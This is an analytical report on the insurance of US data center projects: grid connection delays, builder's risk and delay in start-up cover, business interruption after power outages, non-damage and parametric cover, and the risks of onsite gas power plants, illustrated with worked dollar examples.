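National averages don't show those local limits. In Virginia, data centers already use more than a quarter of the state's electricity, and EPRI expects 41% to 59% by 2030. Up to seven more states, including Arizona, Iowa and Oregon, could pass 20%. 451 Research expects demand for grid power in 2026 to rise by about 28% in Virginia and 36% in Texas, and to more than double in Indiana. A developer in one of these states could wait years for a substation even if national demand grew at half Howden's rate. Howden's reported delays of up to 72 months depend on local queues, so they need separate evidence.

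## Late grid connections and construction insurance

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that builders can put up the shell of a data center in 18 to 24 months in most US markets, but the wait for power now averages four years. In 2022, the wait was 12 to 18 months. It runs from the developer's first request for a connection to the day the utility can deliver the agreed megawatts. A developer who builds too early can end up with a finished building and no power to run it. Fortune (2025) reported that data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty for this reason.

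### Why power arrives late

A utility has to study how each large site would affect the network before it can promise a connection date, and utilities can't keep up with the requests. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, while the highest demand ever recorded in Texas is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, classify 311 GW of these requests as "phantom" demand, but these still take up study time that real projects need. Requiring large users to commit money seems to help. BloombergNEF reports that Ohio Power's pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW under a tariff with this requirement, but it considers most such policies too new to show whether connections get faster.

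Equipment is also scarce. Lovely reports that most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large power transformers. Allianz Commercial's *Q&A* (2026) gives shorter waits of up to 50 weeks for transformers and 80 weeks for switchgear (the switches and breakers that control and protect electrical circuits). The transformer figures may differ because utilities need larger transformers than most of those inside a data center. A developer can have all its own equipment on site and still be waiting for the utility's.

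Permits hold up many projects too. In Foley & Lardner's *Foley 2026 Data Center Survey Report* (2026), roughly half of respondents named energy supply as the greatest obstacle to development, but projects broke down most often over regulation and permitting. Building a private power plant doesn't avoid this problem. A New Mexico campus for the software company Oracle was going to run on gas turbines, but state regulators found that the plants could emit far more nitrogen oxides than the permit applications allowed. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026. Those need a new gas pipeline, which the state refused to let cross state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

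Local opposition has also grown. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad. Allianz Commercial reports that local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 US projects, worth almost $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Before the vote, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that opposition mostly stops projects with no equipment on order and no grid agreement, and only slows well-financed ones. If they are right, insurers will lose some future premium because of the ballot defeats but face few claims, because developers don't buy builder's risk insurance for sites they cannot build on.

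### Where the 72 months comes from

Howden's figure of up to 72 months of added construction time, which Lisay reported, probably predates Howden's research. In September 2023, *High Demand, Power Availability Delays Lead to Record Data Center Construction*, from the property services firm CBRE, reported that construction timelines had been extended by two to four years and "in some cases by as many as six ..." That range, 24 to 72 months, has since circulated without its source or date. TinyFish, for example, gives "24 to 72 months" without a citation. Howden may have made its own count, but the match suggests that its upper figure comes from CBRE.

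CBRE has also described the range in two ways. Patrick Lynch, who leads its data center business, gives two to six years as the total time to complete a new project, compared with one to three years before 2020 (Lynch, in *Planning Ahead*). By his figures, projects take only one to three years longer than before, and labor and supply problems account for part of the added time.

More recent waiting times are a better test of the 72-month figure. If a developer requests power on the day construction starts and finishes the building in 18 to 24 months, the average four-year wait leaves the building idle for another 24 to 30 months. In Northern Virginia, where Lovely puts the average wait for a 100 MW connection at seven years, the building would be idle for 60 to 66 months. An added 72 months is therefore believable in the slowest places but much too long for a typical project.

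Most developers facing a seven-year wait for a grid connection would postpone construction, so most of the delay would pass before any construction policy began. Insurance problems arise mainly when the utility delays the connection after work has started.

### How many projects will be late

Kathryn Burke, who leads US energy and power growth in the specialty business at the broker Marsh, told Arshad that about 50% to 60% of data center projects will probably take longer than the one or two years their developers planned. The average wait for power is four years, so many of those timelines were already unrealistic. The delays Burke expects may therefore come as much from developers' optimism as from any new trouble on the grid.

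Latitude Media (2026) reports that Sightline Climate, a data company, expects 30% to 50% of the large data centers due in 2026 to be late. Sightline found 140 projects worldwide with at least 16 GW planned for the year, of which only 5 GW was under construction. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects missed their dates.

Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute Sightline's count. They say the two largest builders alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the US, and that much of the "delayed" capacity consists of announcements that were never likely to open in 2026. Over six months, their forecast for North America at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that large technology companies build themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites. They sell this forecast, so they have a reason to defend it. Their objection still matters for insurance because projects that never break ground don't need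 construction policies, so the share of insured projects that are delayed is probably lower than Sightline's headline range.

Data center projects that run late are often delayed by several causes at once. At a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, the developer planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months and took 10 or 11. Late suppliers added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the shell. Anyone assessing an insurance claim has to separate causes like these.

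### What a long delay does to builder's risk

An insurer prices a builder's risk policy for a fixed period. Suppose the policy for the example campus costs $9 million for 30 months, or $300,000 a month. Amwins, an insurance broker, says an owner might get the first three months of an extension at the original monthly rate, or $900,000 here. After that, or if the extension runs into another storm season, the price can climb quickly. If the insurer doubled the rate for the next nine months, the 12-month extension would cost $6.3 million in total.

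Some insurers cannot extend a construction policy by a full year at any price, because their treaties with reinsurers can restrict how long the policy lasts. These treaties are standing agreements under which reinsurers share the risks an insurer takes on. Amwins expects future projects to take four to five years, up from about two and a half, which will leave less room for extensions. Owners can agree extension terms when they first buy the policy, but those terms help only if they allow for a realistic date for the utility to connect the site.

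Finished halls without a grid connection remain exposed to fire and storms, and their equipment can deteriorate without steady heating and cooling. Zurich North America describes a site where sudden cold and rapid rewarming caused condensation on components in unheated spaces, which corroded the metal. Builder's risk policies often exclude gradual corrosion, so an insurer may ask whether the damage came from a sudden temperature change or from months of poor storage.

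Where equipment is stored can also affect whether it is insured. Oehninger and Nemeroff, lawyers who write about data center insurance, note that cover for equipment stored off site or in transit depends on the policy's wording. IA Magazine's *Navigating the New Risk Landscape of Data Center Construction* describes a Kentucky project where a power surge wrecked a control room that the builder had assembled in Indiana and shipped to the site. The insurer refused to pay for a replacement because the policy covered only construction in Kentucky, and the builder sued both the insurer and the insurance agency.

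Equipment warranties can also expire before grid power arrives. If a manufacturer's one-year warranty starts at delivery, a transformer that waits 12 months for grid power has no warranty left when it first runs at full load. Builder's risk insurance is a poor substitute because it typically excludes the cost of fixing a defective part, even where it covers damage the part causes to other equipment.

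A late connection also complicates testing. Before handover, engineers start the power, cooling and controls in a set order and run them together. They can do much of this on rented generators, but they have to test again when the grid supply arrives. Each start-up could cause a surge like the one in Kentucky. Many policies cover testing for only a fixed number of days, so an owner who uses up those days on temporary power may have none left for testing on the grid supply.

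Insured value changes most when the chips arrive. If the example campus costs $1.2 billion to build and its tenant installs $2.5 billion of computers, a fire could then destroy three times as much. Amwins says insurance usually follows the financing, so the tenant's computers tend to have their own cover. Where one policy includes them, a rise in their price could leave it short. An escalation clause lets the insured value rise with costs, but typically by no more than 10%, which would raise the computers' insured value from $2.5 billion to $2.75 billion. If a shortage pushed the replacement cost to $3.25 billion, the policy would fall $500 million short. Amwins suggests a higher allowance, or linking the insured value of the chips to a market price index.

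A hall that is finished but has no power may also be covered by neither builder's risk nor property insurance. The construction contract may treat the hall as complete, which can end builder's risk, while the property insurer refuses to begin cover until testing is over. Amwins advises owners to define "handover" precisely and to keep the same insurers for the first year of operation. Snape reports in *Builders’ risk ends where?* that Liberty Mutual and others have started adding a period of operating cover to the end of builder's risk.

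### What goes wrong before opening

Allianz Commercial analyzed data center claims worth about €700 million ($800 million) from across the insurance industry. Fire caused well over half of the cost, followed by natural catastrophes, deliberate acts such as crime and cyberattacks, and power failure. Water damage was the most frequent cause of claims. These figures cover both construction sites and operating data centers, and 53% of the claims by number came from Europe. Weather ranks first among Zurich North America's builder's risk losses, which are a better guide to losses on US construction sites.

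The Allianz study is more useful for the size of individual losses. It describes three at very large sites: damage to outdoor cooling equipment, a fire started by hot work, and a delay in start-up caused by power disturbances. Allianz's press release puts each loss at $50 million to $100 million, though Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Boom Fuels Rising Fire, Water And Business Interruption Losses* gives the same figures in euros, which would be $57 million to $115 million. The third loss doesn't show that insurers pay for late connections, because a power disturbance can lead to a valid claim by damaging equipment, which a line the utility hasn't built yet can't do.

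A delay can cost more than the damage that caused it. *Preparing Builder's Risk Claims During Data Center Construction* (Russo, 2026) describes a storm that lasted less than ten minutes and drove rain into two partly enclosed electrical rooms. The insurer's engineer wanted to dry and clean the wet equipment, but the owner's team said the manufacturer's guidance required full replacement to keep the warranty. The damage came to $20 million, and the nine-month delay added about $35 million in soft costs, which are expenses such as loan interest and site overheads that continue during a delay. Neither figure includes lost revenue. At the example campus, nine months without rent would have cost another $135 million.

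### How delay in start-up cover pays

Delay in start-up (DSU) insurance is meant to replace that lost revenue. A claim goes through five steps:

1. The owner shows that the builder's risk policy covers the physical damage.
2. Experts for both sides compare the actual opening date with the date the project would have met without the damage.
3. They remove any delay that had another cause.
4. The insurer subtracts the waiting period.
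5. The insurer pays the income lost over the remaining days, less any costs the owner saved because the site was closed, up to the limit.

Suppose a main transformer at the example campus short-circuits during testing. The campus has a spare, but the lease entitles the tenant to a site with full backup, so the tenant refuses to move in. A new transformer takes 50 weeks to arrive and two more to install and test, so the opening slips by 12 months. The owner loses $180 million in rent. With a 60-day waiting period, DSU covers about 10 months, or $150 million. If the owner saved $1 million a month in staff and maintenance over those 10 months, the payment falls to $140 million. Builder's risk pays for the transformer separately, less its own deductible.

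Now suppose the transformer works but the utility finishes its line 12 months late. The owner loses the same $180 million, but DSU pays nothing because no insured property was damaged.

Many delays will have both causes. If the transformer fails and the utility is also eight months late, the insurer can argue that the campus could not have opened during those eight months anyway. The damage accounts for only the last four months. After the waiting period, the policy covers two months, and the payment drops from $150 million to $30 million before subtracting saved costs. If the utility were 12 months late, the payment would be zero even though the transformer was insured. Some policies may pay more when causes overlap, so this wording could be worth more than $100 million to the owner.

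Russo, who prepares such claims, advises owners to preserve the project schedule as it stood before the loss, because insurers want the delay caused by the damage separated from every other delay. For a data center, that schedule needs a credible date for grid power. An owner who kept an outdated utility date in the plan will struggle to prove when the campus would have opened.

### Paying for a late utility

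A few kinds of insurance can cover part of the second case. If the utility is late because its new substation burned down, an owner whose DSU cover extends to damage at the utility's property may be able to claim. Non-damage business interruption (NDBI) cover could help in principle, but few insurers are likely to list a missed utility deadline as a covered event, because the developer and the utility know the construction schedule far better than an insurer does.

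Some developers are considering parametric insurance, which pays an agreed sum when a measurement passes a set level, whatever the actual loss. Snape says Liberty Mutual's clients are looking at it for weather that could delay construction or the tenant's arrival. For example, a policy might pay $300,000 for each day that high winds stop the cranes. Such weather cover could help if storms delayed the power line, but it would not cover a permit dispute or a late transformer order. Snape also reports interest in captives, although a captive's owner still bears any loss the captive doesn't reinsure.

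For most owners, contracts offer more protection than insurance. Lovely advises contractors to confirm, before detailed design begins, that the utility has signed a commitment with a delivery date. But BCLP's *How to price grid uncertainty in data center energy contracts* (2026) describes a wide range of risk between an accepted offer and a working connection. A utility is also unlikely to agree to compensate a customer $15 million a month for lost rent. A private company selling power to the site might agree to pay penalties for lateness, but it would probably have to fund them itself. This is because ordinary business interruption cover does not insure fines and penalties, according to McGriff's *As Data Center Demand Accelerates, Utilities Face a New Risk Landscape*.

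The construction contract determines who bears the cost when a building is finished before its grid connection. If the contract counts the work as complete once the building is ready, the owner must pay in full for a building that earns nothing, while interest on the construction loan continues. If the work is complete only when the site is running on grid power, the contractor has to keep staff and insurance in place for another year, and will charge for that risk in its bid. Contractors usually also agree to pay liquidated damages, a fixed sum for each day they are late, but they will try to exclude delays caused by the utility.

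The lease matters most because it determines when rent begins. If the tenant must pay once the building is ready, the owner still collects the $180 million and the tenant bears the cost of the delay. If rent starts only when power arrives, the owner loses the full amount. The two sides could also agree to split the loss at $90 million each. Tenants may also ask for the right to cancel if power has not arrived by a final deadline. An owner who grants that right could lose the whole lease, which would cost far more than a year's rent.

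The owner can also reduce the loss by opening with less power. BloombergNEF finds that non-firm connections, which let the utility cut a site's supply when the grid is under strain, can be available sooner than full ones. If the utility could supply 40 MW on the original date and the lease let the tenant take the halls in stages, the owner would collect $6 million a month. This would reduce the year's loss from $180 million to $108 million.

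## Power outages and business interruption insurance

Once a campus opens, business interruption (BI) insurance replaces delay in start-up (DSU) cover. Like DSU cover, it pays only after physical damage, but a data center can lose power without any. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Data center business interruption exposure starts outside the building* that an undamaged facility can still lose days of operation. Two outages that look the same from inside the building can therefore lead to very different payments, depending on whether physical damage caused them.

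### How a BI claim works

BI insurance is meant to leave the owner roughly where it would have been without the damage. As with DSU, the insurer pays the income lost after the waiting period, minus any saved costs, up to the limit. Lost income is the revenue the site would have earned minus what it actually earned.

Suppose the example campus loses power for five days, its backup generators fail at the start, and the lease lets the tenant stop paying rent while the halls have no power. The owner loses $0.5 million a day, or $2.5 million in total. A 72-hour waiting period excludes the first three days, leaving $1 million. If the outage saves the owner $1 million a month in costs, the insurer subtracts about $67,000 for the last two days and pays about $930,000.

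Whether the owner has a business interruption claim depends as much on the lease as on the policy. If the tenant has to pay rent during an outage, the owner loses no revenue and has no claim.

The payout also depends on when the waiting period starts. If the generators work but run out of fuel after 48 hours, the halls are dark for only the last three days. If the three-day waiting period starts when the halls go dark, it uses up all three, and the insurer pays nothing. If it starts when the utility's supply fails, two days of it have passed before the halls go dark, and the owner can still claim about $1 million.

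Business interruption policies usually also cover reasonable spending that shortens an interruption. If a $300,000 emergency fuel delivery reopens the campus a day sooner, and the policy would have covered that day, the insurer avoids paying $500,000 for lost rent.

### Which power failures BI covers

The table shows what the owner could expect from insurance after a five-day outage, for each of five causes. The owner has business interruption (BI) insurance with service interruption cover, which extends BI to damage at a utility, but no non-damage business interruption (NDBI) insurance.

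| Cause of the outage | Likely payment | Insurance that could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the campus's own switchgear | About $1 million | BI |
| Fire at the utility's substation | About $1 million | Service interruption cover |
| Regional blackout that damages nothing | Nothing | NDBI, if the policy names this event |
| Grid operator's order to cut demand | Nothing | NDBI, if the policy names this event |
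| Cut that the owner agreed to in return for a faster connection | Nothing | Usually none |

A switchgear fire would probably cause an outage longer than five days. Howden's *Insuring data centre projects* warns that long waits for replacement equipment increase business interruption (BI) losses. If the owner has no spare and new switchgear takes 65 weeks to arrive, the low end of the range Zurich North America cites, the campus loses about $228 million in rent. Many BI policies also limit how long they cover losses, and a 12-month limit would leave the owner with about $45 million of that loss. The switchgear itself might cost a few million dollars, which helps explain why the broker Lockton finds that BI often costs more than the physical damage, even after minor incidents (Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), in *Data centre risks shift as market develops*).

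Service interruption cover also requires that the damage at the utility be of a kind the policy covers, and many policies exclude overhead power lines, which storms often bring down. In a long outage, the sublimit can matter more than the waiting period. If the substation takes 60 days to repair, the owner loses $30 million, of which $28.5 million falls after the waiting period. A $10 million sublimit would cap the payment at that amount.

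Two grid connections don't always prevent an outage. Lockton's *Data centre downtime* describes a site whose two power feeds ran through the same underground conduit. Construction work cut both, causing a complete outage and a long negotiation with insurers. Lockton says that when insurers doubt the outside infrastructure, some exclude business interruption losses from utility failure or set a lower limit on them, and some decline to cover the site.

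### Outages without damage

A large blackout can spread without breaking any equipment. When one line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines. If those lines become overloaded, automatic switches disconnect them before they overheat. This protects the utility's property, but it also prevents the physical damage that the data center's owner would need to show in a business interruption claim.

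An owner might still argue that a grid counts as damaged when it can't deliver power. A New Jersey appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2009, in a supermarket cooperative's claim over the 2003 blackout in the northeastern US. But policies define damage differently and other courts may disagree, so an owner can't rely on the argument.

Grid operators can also cut demand to prevent a blackout. In October 2026 the US government issued an emergency order that let a power distributor direct large customers to use their backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). If the generators start, the halls keep running and the owner loses no rent, but running the generators is expensive. At an average load of 70 MW, the example campus would burn about 118,000 gallons of diesel a day, assuming 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. At $4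 a gallon, that is about $470,000, almost as much as the daily rent. BI would not pay for the fuel unless there was insured damage.

If the generators fail after such an order, the owner could lose the full $2.5 million and still have no ordinary BI claim. Some policies cover losses when a public authority closes an area, but usually only if nearby damage led to the closure and people cannot reach the site. An order to reduce electricity use meets neither condition. However, if a generator breaks after the order, equipment breakdown cover may apply because the breakdown is physical damage on site. Wilde advises owners to check whether their policies cover or exclude losses caused by regulation.

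A cut in supply that the owner agreed to in advance is even harder to insure. Insurance covers losses that may or may not happen, but an owner who chose a non-firm connection to get power sooner has accepted that the utility will sometimes reduce the site's supply, so the resulting loss is an expected cost.

That cost may be worth paying. If the utility can cut the campus off for up to 100 hours a year and the tenant pays no rent during those hours, the owner loses at most about $2.1 million a year, while opening a year earlier brings in $180 million. Batteries or generators could reduce the loss, although federal limits on running some emergency engines outside emergencies may restrict generator use. The owner could still seek NDBI for cuts beyond the agreed 100 hours, since those would be unexpected.

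### How often power failures cause outages

In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 47% of respondents reported an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years, compared with 50% in 2025 and 74% in 2020. About 10% of those who had an outage described their worst one as serious or severe, which is roughly one in 20 of all respondents.

Power was the main cause of 56% of the most recent outages, up from the 2025 figure of 45% that Swiss Re cites. The rise is weak evidence that power problems are getting worse. Only 85 people answered the question in 2026, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Uptime Institute considers the 2025 figure unusually low, because power had caused more than half of outages in other recent years.

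The survey doesn't count grid failure as a cause, because a well-designed data center should keep running without the grid. If the grid fails and a generator then doesn't start, the survey attributes the outage to the generator. The 56% therefore mostly measures equipment failures at the data center and is a poor measure of how often the grid fails.

For *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked 129 respondents to name up to three common causes of their power-related outages. Respondents named UPS failures most often (39%), followed by failures of the transfer switches that move a site between power sources (34%) and of generators (28%). The owner has a better chance of showing on-site damage after one of these failures than after a grid failure. But a transfer switch with the wrong settings can cut power to a data hall without breaking anything, and then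 business interruption insurance may not pay.

Some outages have two causes, one involving physical damage and one not. If the grid fails without damage and a generator then breaks, the owner will attribute the loss to the generator, while the insurer may attribute it to the grid. The outcome of the claim could depend on maintenance logs and generator data, so the owner should preserve them.

Most outages also end before a 72-hour waiting period would. Donnellan and colleagues find that 55% of publicly reported outages in 2025 ended within 12 hours. The share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row, but partly because of damaged internet cables, so the rise doesn't show that power failures are lasting longer. The reported outages also include software failures and cyberattacks, and news coverage favors large outages.

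According to DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, the Energy Incident Register shows a sharp rise in incidents. The total can rise even if each operator has fewer outages, because there are more data centers and reporting may have improved. An insurer pricing one campus needs the incident rate per site, while the total is a better guide to how many claims the whole market might face.

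### The July 2026 grid disturbance

The Northern Virginia disturbance of July 22, 2026, shows that many data centers can react to a single event. TechNews' *全球最大資料中心聚落出狀況！3 GW 用電瞬間消失，美國電網一度失衡* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the 3 GW of demand that disappeared was about 3% of the total on PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Voltage and frequency fluctuated as far away as Chicago and returned to normal after about 10 minutes.

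The event was probably minor for business interruption insurers. The backup systems worked as intended, and a 10-minute interruption is far shorter than a typical waiting period. However, the 3,000 MW that left the grid together equals the load of 30 campuses the size of the example. If their backup power had failed and the outage had lasted five days, the owners would have lost $75 million in rent at the example campus's rate.

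Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, points to a similar event in 2024 that was investigated by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. He expects mandatory "ride-through" rules soon, which would require data centers to stay connected during short disturbances. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, also argues that regulators need to address how data centers behave on the grid, not only what they cost other customers.

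Ride-through rules could also reduce outages at data centers by making them switch to backup power less often, since a transfer switch or generator can fail each time. But a data center has to tolerate more voltage variation to stay connected, and its owner will want evidence that this doesn't damage the equipment.

### What the owner owes its tenant

Lost rent may be only a small part of the owner's loss. A service level agreement often requires the owner to give the tenant credits, which are deductions from future bills, when power or cooling falls below the promised standard. Suppose the owner of the example campus must credit one day's rent for every hour without power, up to one month's rent. The credits reach the $15 million maximum after 30 hours. Including the lost rent, the five-day outage costs the owner $17.5 million, of which BI pays about $1 million.

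The owner can also owe credits long before the insurance starts to pay. A one-hour outage would cost this owner $0.5 million in credits, while a 72-hour waiting period would rule out any BI payment. Browne Jacobson's *Data centres and the insurance gap* says that losing power for less than an hour can cost months of revenue because of severe penalty clauses in leases. The law firm gives no example, and such a loss would require much harsher terms than those above, or a right for the tenant to cancel the lease. Its warning is a good reason to read the lease, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate a typical loss.

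A lease may excuse the owner for events outside its control, such as a regional blackout. The tenant can reply that it paid for backup power because the grid might fail. The lease should therefore state whether credits apply when both the grid and the backup fail.

According to Jimenez-Sanchez, Lockton considers revenue lost through breaches of service agreements a major gap in cover. Business interruption insurance does not usually pay penalties, even after damage, so an owner who wants to insure service credits needs separate cover or wording that specifically includes them.

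### What the tenant loses

The tenant's loss can be much larger than the owner's. The computers at the example campus cost $2.5 billion, and Uptime Institute finds that operators replace servers after an average of about 41 months. If their value falls evenly over that period, the computers lose about $2 million in value a day whether they run or not. Five idle days therefore waste about $10 million, four times the owner's lost rent.

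That figure doesn't include revenue. If the tenant earns $5 million a day by selling computing services and cannot move the work elsewhere, a five-day outage costs it $25 million in revenue. A tenant training its own AI model may lose no sales immediately, but it loses time and any work since the last save. Donnellan and colleagues warn that major power failures at AI training sites could be expensive for this reason, even when no customer notices.

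The tenant also has a harder time claiming, because the damage may be at someone else's property. In that case it needs contingent BI, which covers income lost because of damage at another company's site. Wilde says this cover often has low sublimits and restrictive conditions. Some policies cover only direct suppliers. If the landlord buys the electricity and passes it on, the utility isn't the tenant's direct supplier, so a fire at the substation might not qualify. The tenant can avoid a dispute by naming the utility in its policy.

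The largest tenants may not buy much of this cover. Delpuech, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, expects companies to keep all or part of their business interruption risk, especially once sites are operating (*Viewpoint*, 2026). A company with dozens of campuses can move some work to another site, while a smaller cloud company with one large campus has fewer options and needs insurance more.

The tenant's customers may also claim on their own policies. In the survey Donnellan and colleagues cite, 18% of organizations had insurance against outages at cloud providers. One power failure could therefore lead to claims from the landlord, the tenant and many of the tenant's customers.

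### Insurance for outages without damage

Non-damage business interruption (NDBI) insurance can fill part of the gap if the policy names events such as a regional blackout or a grid operator's order to reduce demand. After one of these events, the owner calculates its lost income as it would under ordinary business interruption insurance, but doesn't have to prove damage.

If the example campus had non-damage business interruption (NDBI) insurance for such orders with a 72-hour waiting period, the policy would pay about $1 million for a five-day power cut. With a 24-hour waiting period, it would pay about $2 million. These amounts assume that the generators fail and the tenant stops paying rent. When the generators work, the owner can recover fuel costs only if the policy explicitly covers them.

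The insured event needs to be described carefully, because "failure of the public power supply" might not include an order for the campus to disconnect while the grid is still working. The insurer will want to exclude power cuts that the owner agreed to and outages caused by poor maintenance.

Parametric insurance pays a fixed amount, so the insurer doesn't have to calculate the loss. A policy might pay $500,000 for each full day without grid power at the campus's meter, starting on the second day, up to $5 million. A five-day outage would pay $2 million. The owner could use the money for lost rent, fuel or credits to the tenant.

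The main drawback is that the payment may not match the loss. If the grid fails but the generators run throughout, the outage triggers a $2 million payment even though the owner has lost no rent, so some contracts limit the payment to the actual loss. If the grid works but a transfer switch fails, the policy pays nothing, however large the owner's loss.

Measuring power at the computers would match the owner's loss more closely than measuring it at the grid connection, and Lockton reports interest in parametric policies that pay after defined performance failures. Insurers have reason to be cautious about this design, because the owner controls much of the risk and can more easily influence a measurement at the computers. Among operators in the 2026 survey who had an outage, 89% said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

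Insurance Business' *As data centres expand across Australia and New Zealand insurers are rethinking* describes parametric cover as an addition to a normal insurance program, particularly for natural catastrophes and shutdowns without damage. That seems sensible, since a fixed daily payment would be a poor substitute for property insurance after a large fire.

Owners have to negotiate the limit for these policies, and the largest limits in the market are a poor guide to what they can get. Aon's program for data centers offers up to $5 billion (Snape, 2026, *Data center insurance's next challenges*), but that total is for a whole project, so an owner may not be able to buy that much cover against blackouts. The average project has a construction value of about $1.9 billion. In June 2026, *AM Best warns P&C insurers to rethink data center coverage* (Rosanes) reported that AI investment was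 straining the insurance capacity available for BI. Insurers with little room for ordinary BI are unlikely to offer large NDBI limits cheaply.

### Why one blackout worries insurers

Blackouts are more dangerous for an insurer than fires because one blackout can cause claims at many sites at once, a problem called accumulation. For example, an insurer might cover 100 campuses, each with a one-in-50 chance every year of a $2 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about two a year, costing $4 million. If a single blackout hits all 100 campuses once every 50 years, the average cost is still $4 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $200 million in the year of the blackout. It needs far more capital to survive that year, and it will charge customers for holding that capital.

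The insurer can reduce the problem by covering sites on different grids. The mainland US has three main grids, covering the east, the west and most of Texas, so 100 campuses spread across all three are safer to insure than 100 in Northern Virginia. But data centers tend to cluster, and sites that don't share a power line may still depend on the same fuel suppliers.

Backup generators make a simultaneous loss less likely, but fuel shortages could stop many of them within a few days of each other. Donnellan and colleagues find that 65% of operators include fuel supplies in their risk assessments, but only 39% include risks that spread through other companies. An insurer that covers several sites in one region should ask which fuel suppliers they use and which customers those suppliers would serve first in a shortage.

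To price cover that doesn't require physical damage, insurers also need operating data that many of them don't have, as Browne Jacobson notes. A record of short outages would help them price equipment failures, but it would be little help in pricing a regional blackout that happens once in several decades.

Chris Ives, a partner at the law firm Fenchurch Law, told Insurance Times that it is probably "only a matter of time" before a loss affecting many customers tests policy wordings. Disputes would be more likely where policies don't mention blackouts, since insurer and customer could each interpret the omission in their own favor.

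### What regulators have settled

Wood's *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (November 25, 2026) compared three prudential regulators, which oversee the financial strength of firms such as banks and insurers. Each responded to data center risk differently, and none settled who should bear the losses when a facility has an outage.

A prudential regulator can check whether a bank could keep serving customers during an outage, or whether an insurer has enough capital to pay its claims. These checks don't determine how a landlord and a tenant divide the cost of an outage. Stricter rules could still affect the market, for example by making banks demand better backup from their data centers or by making insurers hold more capital against blackouts.

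The utility is unlikely to pay much either. US utilities' supply terms usually limit their liability for interruptions, often to cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. If the grid operator orders the five-day cut and the owner has no NDBI cover, how much of the loss the owner and tenant each bear depends on the lease.

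## Onsite power plants and the risks they bring

A data center with its own power plant can open before the utility finishes its power line, and it can keep running when the grid operator orders large customers to disconnect. But the owner must also buy fuel, maintain the machinery and deal with neighbors who may sue. Utilities and their insurers have dealt with these risks for decades, while most data center owners are new to them.

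### What developers are building

Most of the planned plants would burn natural gas. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the main types of equipment.

| Equipment | Output of one unit | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed gas engines | 0.5 to 4.5 MW | Losing one unit matters little | A large site needs hundreds |
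| Medium-speed gas engines | 5 to 20 MW | Utilities rarely compete for them | They need electricians whom the data center also needs |
| Aeroderivative turbines (adapted jet engines) | 30 to 115 MW | They can raise output within 5 to 8 minutes | Long waits for delivery |
| Heavy-duty turbines | About 400 MW | They use the least fuel when paired with steam turbines | Long waits for delivery |
| Fuel cells | Many small modules | Low air pollution | Little experience at very large sites |

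Most early orders were for turbines, and manufacturers' first open delivery slots are now after 2030. Developers have since turned to engines. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 of them, each producing 4.25 MW. Fuel cells make electricity through a chemical reaction without burning fuel, which can make permits easier to get.

Small nuclear reactors may come later. Gallagher considers nuclear risks relatively well defined in the US because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out how operators must cover claims after an accident. The act deals with harm to the public, so an owner would still need to insure its own lost rent during a long shutdown.

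Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computers, or $500 million for the 100 MW example campus. They also estimate that an AI company can earn up to $100 billion a year from a gigawatt, which would repay the plant in under three weeks. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* gives a figure of $10 billion to $12 billion a year, which would repay it in five or six months. Even at the lower figure, a company that waited two years for the grid would lose far more revenue than the plant costs to build.

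### How much of it exists

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 onsite gas plants with a combined capacity of over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). That exceeds the 110 GW in Howden's off-grid scenario. But only 4.9 GW was operating and 15.8 GW was under construction, together 18% of the total. The 115 GW probably includes spare units, so the plants could not reliably supply their data centers with that much power.

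These counts come from Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, and they have changed quickly. In mid-2026, Cleanview's chief executive, Thomas, found about 2 GW operating and 1 GW under construction. In October, Thomas (2026) reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. That implies about 4 GW, far less than the 15.8 GW in Newsroom America's November article. Cleanview had just started tracking each generating unit separately, which may explain part of the difference.

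Equipment orders are a better guide than announcements to how much onsite power will be built. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for onsite plants at AI data centers, but they also describe speculators who paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them.

Some announced plants may never open. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes Project Matador, which its developer, Fermi America, lists as under construction even though satellite images showed no noticeable work for months. Fermi had no tenant and so could not raise the money to build. A large buyer makes a project more credible. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Amazon has acquired a West Texas site with plans for 35 turbines producing up to 7.65 GW.

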